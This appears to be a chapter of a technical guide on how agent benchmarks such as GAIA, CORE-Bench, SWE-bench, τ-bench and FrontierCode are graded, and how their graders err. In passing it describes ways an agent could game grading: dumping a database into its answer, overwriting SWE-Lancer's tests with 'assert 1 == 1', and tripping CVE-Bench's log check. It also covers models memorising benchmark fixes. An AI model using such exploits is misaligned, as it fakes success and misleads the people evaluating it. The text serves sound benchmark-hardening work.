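Exact match is the simplest way to grade short answers. A short program converts the agent's answer and the reference answer to a standard form, and accepts the agent's answer only if the two then match. GAIA grades this way, and so does Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

### GAIA's scorer step by step

Hugging Face publishes GAIA's scoring code, which fits on a page. The reference answer, and not the question, determines which rule applies:

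1. If the agent gave no answer, the scorer treats its answer as the word "None".
2. If the reference is a number, the scorer deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and converts the rest to a number. Text that it can't convert becomes infinity, which won't match any ordinary reference. The two numbers have to be equal.
3. If the reference is not a number but contains a comma or semicolon, it is a list. The scorer splits both answers at every comma and semicolon. The lists must have the same length and match item by item, in order. Capitals and spaces in text items don't matter, but punctuation does.
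4. Any other reference is a string. The scorer removes spaces and punctuation from both answers, changes them to lower case and compares them.

The table shows five answers graded by these rules. The seagull example comes from a comment in the code, and the other reference answers come from questions that Mialon and colleagues published.

| Reference | Agent's answer | What the scorer does | Result |
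|---|---|---|---|
| 89706.00 | $89,706.00 | Deletes the dollar sign and comma | Accepted |
| seagull | Sea gull. | Removes the space, full stop and capital | Accepted |
| White; 5876 | white, 5876 | Splits both into two matching items | Accepted |
| 90 | 90 participants | Can't convert the text to a number | Rejected |
| White; 5876 | White; 5,876 | Splits the answer into three items | Rejected |

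The last answer is correct. The question asks which member of a group of astronauts spent the least time in space, and for how many minutes. The agent must separate the name and number with a semicolon and "use commas as thousands separators". The scorer splits the list at commas before it deletes them from numbers, so an agent with the correct answer passes only if it ignores the instruction about commas.

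Exact match also rejects "90 participants", even though it contains the right number. This is harsh but consistent with GAIA's standard prompt, which tells agents to leave out units unless the question asks for them.

Normalising can also make the scorer accept wrong answers. If the reference were the date 1/11/2020, the scorer would reduce both it and 11/1/2020 to 1112020, and so would accept the wrong date.

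Two teams that both report exact match may be using different rules. *Memento* (2025), a paper on an agent that learns from past cases, says that the standard normalisation removes articles such as "the". Hugging Face's code doesn't, so "the seagull" would not match "seagull". OpenJarvis' *gaia exact* adds a language model as a fallback to the matching rules, which could accept correct answers that the rules reject but also adds the model's own mistakes. A GAIA score from a team's own software is comparable with the leaderboard only if the team used the same scorer. Anyone who rewrites the scorer should at least test it on known cases, as Hazy Research's *test gaia eval* does with missing answers and lists of the wrong length.

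### What exact match requires of the questions

Exact match costs almost nothing to run. It gives the same answer the same mark every time, so if an agent's score changes between runs, its answers must have changed. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA recommends the benchmark for measuring consistency across repeated runs, because each question has one checkable answer.

Human grading is slower than exact matching, and model judges are harder to trust. Mialon and colleagues argue that human grading becomes less practical as tasks get more complex, and that model judges can have subtle biases, such as favoring the first answer presented. A matching program does not have these biases, and its mistakes are easy to reproduce and fix.

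These benefits depend on how people write the questions. Each question needs a single short answer, because the program marks an equally good alternative wrong if nobody listed it. The answer also has to stay the same over time, so some questions name a date. One GAIA question compares a pint of ice cream with federal butterfat standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020", and the astronaut question specifies August 2023. Naming a date helps only if the agent can still find the old information.

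The question must state the format too. The ice cream question asks for a plus or minus sign and a number rounded to one decimal place. Without the rounding instruction, an agent that answered 4.58 would be marked wrong because the reference answer is +4.6.

Finally, the answer has to be hard to guess. An agent that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, and if a task has three independent ones, it will get them all right one time in eight. Some answers are easier to guess than the number of options would suggest. In one task from CORE-Bench, the research-reproduction benchmark, the agent had to name the blue line in a chart. It could guess the label without making the chart, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order.

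### False rejects from wording and format

*Memento* criticises exact match for ignoring the many ways to express an answer. On some other question sets it uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. F1 penalises different wording less than exact match does, but it can also give credit to a wrong answer. If the reference is "63 minutes", the answer "53 minutes" shares one of its two words and scores 0.5.

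Many false rejects happen before any comparison, when a program called a parser looks for the final answer in the agent's output. Zhu and colleagues describe a parser for the MATH dataset that expects the answer to start with "Answer:". If the prompt doesn't mention this, a correct solution that ends with "The result is 12" may be rejected. They also cite a finding by Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger, who developed the maths-answer checker Math-Verify, that such hidden assumptions understated performance by 5.3%.

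The simplest fix is to give the agent a separate field for its answer. GAIA's leaderboard does this by having developers submit the answer separately from the reasoning. The developer's scaffold then has to extract the answer correctly, and an extraction error will look like a failure by the agent.

### Substring matching and padded answers

Substring matching is more lenient than exact matching because it accepts any response that contains the reference text. This suits benchmarks such as τ-bench, where the agent talks to a customer in full sentences and an exact match would reject almost everything it said. But a response can contain the right text without giving the right answer. For example, "90" matches "1990", and "refundable" matches "non-refundable".

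An agent can also pass by listing everything. Zhu and colleagues built one that outputs all the data in τ-bench's database, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% and 6%, so substring matching accounts for only the other 2 and 3.6 percentage points, which come from tasks that look for particular text in the agent's response.

WebArena, the web-browsing benchmark, grades answers using exact matching, substring matching and a model judge. Zhu and colleagues found two faults in this grading. The substring matching ignores irrelevant text, so an agent can pass by copying out large parts of a page. When the correct answer is that the task is impossible, the model judge accepts an empty reply. The researchers estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2%, but they don't say how much of this comes from each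 fault.

In one example, which involves only the model judge, a task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked this correct. Exact match on a single number, or even a substring search for "63", would have caught the error.

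A well-behaved agent is unlikely to print a whole database, so the τ-bench result mainly shows how an agent could exploit the grading. This matters more when software tunes the scaffold automatically, because making answers longer would raise the score and the software would keep the change. Benchmark developers can prevent this by limiting the length of answers and by never requiring only trivial text, such as the "4" that some τ-bench tasks require.

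### CORE-Bench's prediction intervals

Grading numbers takes more care when the correct answer varies from run to run. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) has 181 questions about the results of 90 published papers, with half the papers for training and half for testing. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file. It has to install the software, run the code and report particular results, such as a model's accuracy or the label on a line in a figure. Each paper has one to eight questions, and the agent must get all of them right to pass the task.

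Some of the code uses random numbers, so a correct reproduction may differ slightly from the reference result. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of one further run 95% of the time.

The interval follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that the $n$ manual runs and the agent's run are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent's result has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average of the manual runs has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between them therefore has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. Nobody knows $\sigma$, so the grader estimates it with $s$, the standard deviation of the manual runs. To allow for the error in that estimate, it uses the $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. If $\bar{x}$ is the average of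 the manual runs, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{0.975,\,n-1} \; s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With three runs, $t$ is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends about 5 standard deviations either way. If the runs give accuracies of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, then $s$ is 0.01 and the grader accepts anything from 0.77 to 0.87. The range is this wide because three runs are too few to estimate reliably how much results vary.

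The interval is useless for very noisy results. Siegel and colleagues excluded one paper whose code gave a probability of 0.42 on one run and 0.78 on the next. With only those two runs, the formula would give an interval from about −3.4 to 4.6, which includes every possible probability.

The opposite problem occurs when the runs agree exactly, because $s$ is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied, so for nearly all the numeric questions the grader was in effect using exact match, without the rounding rules that exact match needs. If a figure shows an accuracy of 0.82 on all three runs, the grader accepts only 0.82. An agent fails if it reports the unrounded value, 0.8214, from a text file, or if its computer returns 0.8200000000000001.

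Three identical runs don't prove that a result never varies. In one task, all three manual runs gave the same answer, and the developers didn't discover that it could vary until several agents had failed for no apparent reason. If a different answer appears in 20% of runs, three runs will miss it 51% of the time.

Such errors matter more when a task requires every answer to be right. If the grader had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct answer, an agent that answered all eight questions in a task correctly would still fail the task 34% of the time.

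### Regrading Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmark's hardest level with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. It scored 78% under the automatic grader, well above its score with the standard scaffold. Carlini noticed that several failures looked like grading errors.

The benchmark's developers checked the grading by hand and published the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. In eight tasks, the grader had rejected valid answers because of small numerical differences or because the question allowed more than one interpretation. The developers marked all eight correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, with two tasks still failed.

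The score rose from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44, a gain of seven, although the developers corrected eight. The difference would make sense if the agent had previously passed the task they removed, but that would be strange because the task was impossible to reproduce.

Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows both scores for this agent but only automatic scores for the others. The next agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, scored 62.2%. Comparing that with 95.5% would be unfair, because some of the second agent's 17 failures may also be grading errors. The gap between the two agents' automatic scores is 15.6 points.

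The recheck also looked mainly for errors that had lowered the score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later used language models to search the logs of both successful and failed rollouts, then checked the flagged cases by hand. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which the agent could get the answer from existing files without reproducing the research. Four tasks had both problems, so 31 of the 45 needed to be changed or removed. Some of the passes counted in the 95% may therefore have been undeserved.

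Only seven of the 15 faulty tasks had grading errors. Of the other eight, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had the wrong reference answer. That question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the reference gave the lowest, an error that better matching cannot fix.

For the corrected benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues made four changes to the grader:

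- It allows tiny numerical differences at the ends of each interval.
- It accepts an unrounded result when the reference is a rounded version of it.
- It treats the logical values true and false the same as the words.
- It accepts several answers to some questions. In one task, for example, a group's actual name differs from its label in the figure, and either now passes.

The first change uses the default tolerance of a standard Python function, which is one part in 100,000 plus 0.00000001. This works for accuracies but not for very small numbers. If the reference were a p-value of one in a trillion, the grader would accept an answer thousands of times larger.

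### Why strong agents expose grading errors

When Siegel and colleagues released CORE-Bench, the best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. The grader would have wrongly rejected some correct answers, but agents often got stuck installing software and never produced those answers.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves and $f$ the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects. If there are no false accepts, the share of recorded failures that are the grader's fault is

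$$\frac{pf}{1 - p + pf}$$

For Opus 4.5, $p$ was 42/44 and the grader rejected about 8 of the 42 correct solutions, so $f$ was about 0.19. The formula gives 80% as the share of recorded failures that were grading errors. For an agent that solves 25% of the tasks, the same grader would account for only 6% of the failures, so someone reading that agent's failed rollouts would find about one grading error in every 17.

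In practice $f$ probably rises as agents improve. The developers found that Opus 4.5 often used a correct method they hadn't expected, and the grader rejected the slightly different result. Newer software can also change the result. One task gives a different answer with Python 3.12 than with Python 3.6, which the original researchers used.

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that nobody could have anticipated all these problems before agents became strong. That is convincing for unexpected methods and future software versions, but less so for rounding. The developers could have found the rounding errors in 2024, without any agent, by giving the grader each correct answer in several forms: rounded, unrounded and with a tiny numerical error. They could also have submitted a few wrong answers to check that the grader rejected them, and all of these checks take only minutes per question.

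Once agents score above about 80%, reading every failure takes little work and is likely to be worthwhile. On 45 tasks, that is nine rollouts or fewer. Whoever reads them should also check a sample of passes, because correcting only the failures can only raise the score. For benchmarks too large to check by hand, people can grade a sample and use the exact-match grader's error rates on it to adjust the score.

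### The reserve test set

Opus 4.5's result led CORE-Bench's developers to open their reserve test set, which they had built from different, undisclosed papers. Nadgir and colleagues developed CORE-Bench OOD from a pool of 30 tasks written at the same time as the original benchmark, and this pool is probably the reserve set. CORE-Bench OOD tests agents mostly on engineering and physics, which the original benchmark did not cover.

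The reserve set needed as much repair as the first set. In a first round of checks, Nadgir and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 tasks, edited eight and added six. After running 12 more agents, they found more errors and removed five more tasks, which left 19. A reserve set avoids overfitting because nobody has tested agents on it, but for the same reason nobody has found its mistakes. Developers should write more tasks than they need, because they will probably have to discard a large share of them.

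The 12 agents scored between 84% and 100% on the final version. This suggests that the high scores on the original benchmark were not due mainly to overfitting, though 19 tasks are too few to show much more. Even a perfect score has a 95% interval that extends down to 83%. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers found the last five faulty tasks by examining these same agents' failures.

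### Abstentions and format violations

Exact match gives an agent zero for either a wrong answer or no answer. This is reasonable for a headline score, because the agent didn't do the task in either case. But a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, because a scientist may publish it when they would otherwise have known to keep working.

Agents with similar scores can fail for very different reasons. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures on CORE-Bench v1.1 by cause. With Claude Opus 4.5, the scaffolds OpenCode and CORE-Agent both scored 82.1%. Across all the models tested with each scaffold, OpenCode gave up or ran out of time in 14 of its 20 failures. CORE-Agent did so in only five of its 26 failures, and in 14 others it computed the wrong thing.

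If wrong answers cost nothing, an agent should always guess. The original CORE-Agent prompt for the easiest level told the model, "If you are unsure of what to do, make your best guess." A benchmark can discourage guessing by awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. An agent whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects $p - c(1-p)$ points, so answering is worthwhile only if

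$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The agent should answer when it is more than 50% confident if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and when it is more than 75% confident if a wrong answer loses 3 points. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies between users, so it is more useful to publish the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers and let readers choose the penalty.

This system would work badly for agents that can't judge their own answers. Nadgir and colleagues tested five agents, which stated an average confidence of 32% but were right 93% of the time. With a 1-point penalty, agents that acted on such estimates would withhold many correct answers.

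A missing answer must never match a reference by accident. GAIA's scorer turns a missing answer into "None", so an agent that returned nothing would pass any question whose reference was the word "None". WebArena's judge had a similar flaw with empty replies to impossible tasks. When a task is impossible, the benchmark should require the agent to say so.

Zhu and colleagues count a violation of a stated format as a genuine failure. This is a sensible default, especially when another program will read the output, provided that the benchmark states the format clearly and its grader accepts every answer that complies. GAIA's astronaut question does not meet both conditions. If the prompt never stated the format, the benchmark is at fault, and its developers should regrade the answer.

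Format problems used to matter much more. In 2024, general-purpose agents on CORE-Bench often failed to create the required report file or used the wrong field names. Siegel and colleagues added an automatic check of the file and some hints about the tasks, and GPT-4o mini's score on the easiest level rose from 8.9% to 44.4%. They didn't test the check separately, so its share of the gain is unknown. Of the 56 failures on v1.1, only one was a format mismatch and two were rounding errors.

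Time limits caused more of the failures, 17 of the 56. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had computed the correct result when the 45-minute limit expired, but the benchmark's software had not yet collected the answer, so the run counted as a failure under the rules. Reporting timeouts separately would let readers see how much of an agent's score depends on the limit.

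## Grading by running tests or inspecting the final state

Exact-match grading needs a short answer, which many agent tasks don't produce. A coding agent edits code, and a customer-service agent changes a database. Graders usually check code by running tests on it. For other changes, they compare the final state of the environment with a target state.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

In a SWE-bench task, the agent gets a bug report or request and the code from before the programmer's fix, but not the tests. It submits a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

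- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix. They check whether the patch solves the problem.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the programmer's fix. They check whether the patch breaks anything else.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups, so one bad test is enough to reject a correct patch. Bad tests are common because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that other people might write.

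OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of two kinds of false reject. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The programmer's fix included a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch without it fails with an import error. In the other example, the description covers only a missing solution in a function for modular equations, but the programmer's fix addressed three reported problems. The tests check all three, so models often fail after fixing only the one described.

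Loose tests cause the opposite error by accepting incorrect programs. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, and it compares the code's output with a reference program's on random inputs. For some tasks, the correct output is the same for every input. For example, the softmax function turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive numbers that sum to 1, so the mean of its output is always $1/n$, and a program that ignores its input and returns $1/n$ would pass. Zhu and colleagues also found that the tests varied the input values but never the data's shape or memory layout. After adding tests for such cases, they estimated that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

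### UTBoost and loose tests in SWE-bench

One SWE-bench task concerns a function that fits a curve to pairs of $x$ and $y$ values and must handle missing data. The original test removed $x$ and $y$ from the same rows, so an IBM agent's patch passed even though it raises an error whenever only one of the two values is missing.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for more cases like this. They had GPT-4o read each bug report and the existing tests, find where to add tests, and write new ones. They then ran the new tests on the programmer's fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. If a patch behaved differently from the fix, at least one of them had to be wrong, and two of the researchers examined the case by hand. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task, or $800 for a set of 500.

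In SWE-bench Verified, 26 tasks (the 5.2% that Zhu and colleagues cite) had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed those tests, but 92 were wrong.

Parsing errors let through almost as many wrong patches. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log, and its parser misread some lines. In one case it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. If the parser can't identify a test, that test can't count against a patch. Yu and colleagues corrected the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks and found 79 wrong patches that had passed.

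The two faults together accounted for 169 wrong patches from 45 agents, which is fewer than four per agent, or about 0.75 percentage points on 500 tasks. The top agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which left it tied with the runner-up. Eleven of the 45 rankings changed, mostly because the agents' scores were so close. The standard error of a score near 50% on 500 tasks is 2.2 points, so many of those rankings were already unreliable.

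The count of 26 is a minimum. The method needs a patch that passes the original tests, so it couldn't examine the 92 or so tasks that no agent had solved. It also misses a gap in the tests if no agent happened to write an incorrect patch that passed because of it.

### OpenAI's review of 138 failed problems

OpenAI looked mainly for false rejects. It reviewed 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 problems flawed.

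| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited sample, which consisted of problems that a model kept failing. Tests that reject correct patches make a model fail, so such a sample will contain an unusually large number of them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. Because the audit didn't cover the other 362, the share for the whole set is at least 16.4%, which already exceeds Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

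OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model often failed, which makes loose tests harder to find because they help a model pass. Yu and colleagues could examine only tasks that some agent had passed. Neither audit gives a total error rate for the benchmark.

If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve without knowing the original fix, an agent that didn't know the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The best score when OpenAI published its review was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

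### The evidence that models had memorised fixes

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, but the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1. It may have learned this from Django's public release notes rather than from the fix, but either source would help it pass.

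OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns, trying different prompts to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5 had the description, the fix and the tests, so in the strongest cases a second model judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some fixes or descriptions, but OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each one had memorized.

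The published examples are not equally strong evidence. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, which strongly suggests that it was trained on the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so the model may have memorized only the old file, which any agent attempting the task can read.

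### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its July 2026 audit.

In the audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents with access to each task's code investigated it several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the full set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

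The reviewers disagreed most about loose tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault on 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so on 4.1%. The agents may have been worse at imagining wrong patches that would pass.

Known faults affect at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and between 27% and 34% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The headline figures, 59.4% for Verified and about 30% for Pro, make Pro look cleaner only because the Verified figure covers just part of the set. The two audits searched in different ways, so they don't prove that Pro is worse, but they provide no evidence that it is better.

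### Comparing the final state with a target

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play a customer who contacts the agent with a request. The agent has a company policy to follow and tools for reading and changing records. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the state that a correct sequence of tool calls would produce.

Agents can reach the target by any route, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. But *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that checking the end state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation. An agent that cancelled the wrong booking and then restored it would pass.

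The do-nothing agent that passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks also appears perfectly consistent. Yao and colleagues measure reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at a task. For most agents, pass^k falls as $k$ grows, but the do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% for any $k$.

The tasks that the do-nothing agent passes are still useful, because refusing a refund that the policy forbids is part of the job. An agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35% overall, so it must have failed some of these tasks. The mistake is combining them in one score with tasks that require a change. If the benchmark reported the two groups separately, the do-nothing agent would score 100% on the first and close to zero on the second, and readers could see that it isn't competent.

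OSWorld's browser tasks had false rejects instead, because changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured a 28-point drop in the score of the agent UI-TARS. Since 13 of 46 is 28.3%, the drop can be that large only if the agent did all 13 broken tasks correctly. An agent that did half of them correctly would lose about 14 points.

State checks can also cover too little. The τ-bench grader compares the whole database, but OSWorld's graders check only the parts of the final state relevant to the task, so an agent could complete the task, delete an unrelated file and still pass. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit flaws in websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause, and the grader searched the database's log for the command that causes the pause instead of checking whether the pause happened. An agent could pass by including the command anywhere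 in a query, even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues compiled the lessons from such faults into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Ten items cover task validity, including whether old data is cleared between tasks and whether the answers are kept where the agent can't reach them. The items on outcome validity depend on the grading method. For a benchmark that compares states, for example, one item is whether the target includes every acceptable result. The 13 items on reporting include whether the developers published confidence intervals.

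They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and gave one point for each item satisfied.

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 13 |
| τ-bench | 10 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | 9 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 12 of 13 |
| OSWorld | 8 of 10 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | 8 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 13 |
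| KernelBench | 8 of 10 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 13 |
| GAIA | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 7 of 13 |
| BIRD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 13 |

Of the ten benchmarks, seven missed at least one item on task validity, seven missed at least one on outcome validity, and all missed some on reporting. Only Cybench got full marks for both kinds of validity.

These totals treat trivial and serious faults alike. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, lost its point for task validity because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, lost two points because an agent could overwrite the files in its password-protected test archive without the password. An agent that replaced them with a test such as "assert 1 == 1" would score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

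Some of the checklist's scores are also doubtful. GAIA got a point for an environment that doesn't change, although its questions depend on the live web. SWE-bench Verified got full marks for task validity partly because a programmer had already fixed every bug, but OpenAI's audit later showed that many of those tasks are nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. The checklist is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for ranking benchmarks.

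### A do-nothing agent and a known solution

Every benchmark developer should run two of the checks, which cost very little because they don't need a language model. A do-nothing agent should score zero, and a known correct solution should pass every time. Yet in Zhu and colleagues' assessment of ten benchmarks, only GAIA's developers had reported a result for a trivial agent, in their case a search engine. Six of the ten had known solutions that a program could run.

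Running a do-nothing agent on τ-bench before its release would have revealed that such an agent scores 38%. Replaying known solutions after the websites changed would have revealed OSWorld's broken tasks. Benchmarks that depend on outside services need their known solutions replayed before every round of testing.

However, a benchmark can pass both checks and still have serious faults. SWE-bench should pass them by design, because unchanged code fails the fail-to-pass tests and the programmer's own fix passes every test. The overly strict and overly loose tests that the audits found can still produce both results. To find such tests, developers need to submit a plausible wrong solution, which the grader should reject, and a correct solution that differs from the reference, which it should accept.

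### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A patch can fix the bug and still be badly written. To see how often this happens, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches covered 95 issues in three repositories and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written each patch.

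The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

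The gap depends heavily on the adjustment and is 34.9 points without it. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply an average score of about 58% by the tests and 23% by the maintainers. With only 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large across the whole range.

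Only some of the rejections show that the tests were wrong. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and those are false accepts. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests weren't meant to measure.

METR also checked for false rejects, using 31 patches that had failed the tests. It found only one issue, out of 27, where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted a problem as flawed if its tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not a model had written one, while METR counted only cases where the tests had rejected an actual patch that was good enough to merge. OpenAI also selected problems that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR included much weaker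 models, which had more genuine failures.

METR favored the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. But it also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. All five models are more than a year old, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to current agents.

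### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to grade patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a first version with 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. A patch scores zero if it fails any of the maintainers' criteria marked as "blockers". Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

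The grader runs ordinary tests, but it also has methods for what they miss:

- It runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they have to fail. If they pass, they can't detect the bug.
- It limits which files the patch may change and how many lines.
- It has a language model adapt the reference tests to the agent's choice of names, which would solve the `get_annotation` problem.
- It has a model judge assess qualities such as style.

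In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of behaviour could detect the difference. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its messages, the first line of the warning would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

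The task authors also ran the two checks that SWE-bench lacked. They tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and they wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer false accepts and in another as fewer false accepts and false rejects. They give little detail about how they decided which patches were actually correct.

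Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project merged, often because reviewers found cases that the merged fix had missed. SWE-bench uses merged fixes as its reference solutions, so some of them probably have similar gaps.

FrontierCode 2.0 separates models much more clearly than FrontierCode 1.1. The same eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 first on both. Because a passing patch can earn less than full marks, Opus 5.5 must have met all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts on 2.0.

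Many of the new criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that an agent could infer from the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent has to fix both. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's view of what a fair test is. OpenAI counted tests for unstated behaviour as flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but its later audit objected only to requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer, such as the name that the original programmer gave a function, `get_annotation`.

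People will disagree about cases between those extremes, and outsiders can't settle these disputes for FrontierCode because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. An independent group with access to the tasks could settle them by giving experienced programmers only the prompt and the code, then counting how many meet each unstated requirement. A requirement that most of them miss shouldn't be a blocker.

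## Measuring a grader's errors against human judgement

Running a do-nothing agent or a known solution can expose a faulty grader without human labels, but it doesn't show how often the grader is wrong on real rollouts. Measuring that requires people to grade some of the same rollouts. This is especially important for model judges (language models that read a rollout and decide whether it succeeded), because they have no explicit rules to check for mistakes.

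### Labelling a sample blind

The sample should cover every agent in the comparison, and it should include both rollouts that the grader accepted and rollouts that it rejected.

Suppose a grader accepted 600 of 1,000 rollouts and rejected 400. People label 200 of each, chosen at random.

| Human label | Accepted by the grader | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 193 of 200, representing 579 | 25 of 200, representing 50 |
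| Wrong | 7 of 200, representing 21 | 175 of 200, representing 350 |

Each labelled acceptance represents three rollouts and each labelled rejection two. The agents therefore got about 629 of the 1,000 rollouts right, and the grader accepted 579 of those, or 92%. It also accepted 21 of the 371 wrong results, or about 6%. Without this weighting, the rates would be 89% and 4%, because rejections make up half the sample but only 40% of the rollouts.

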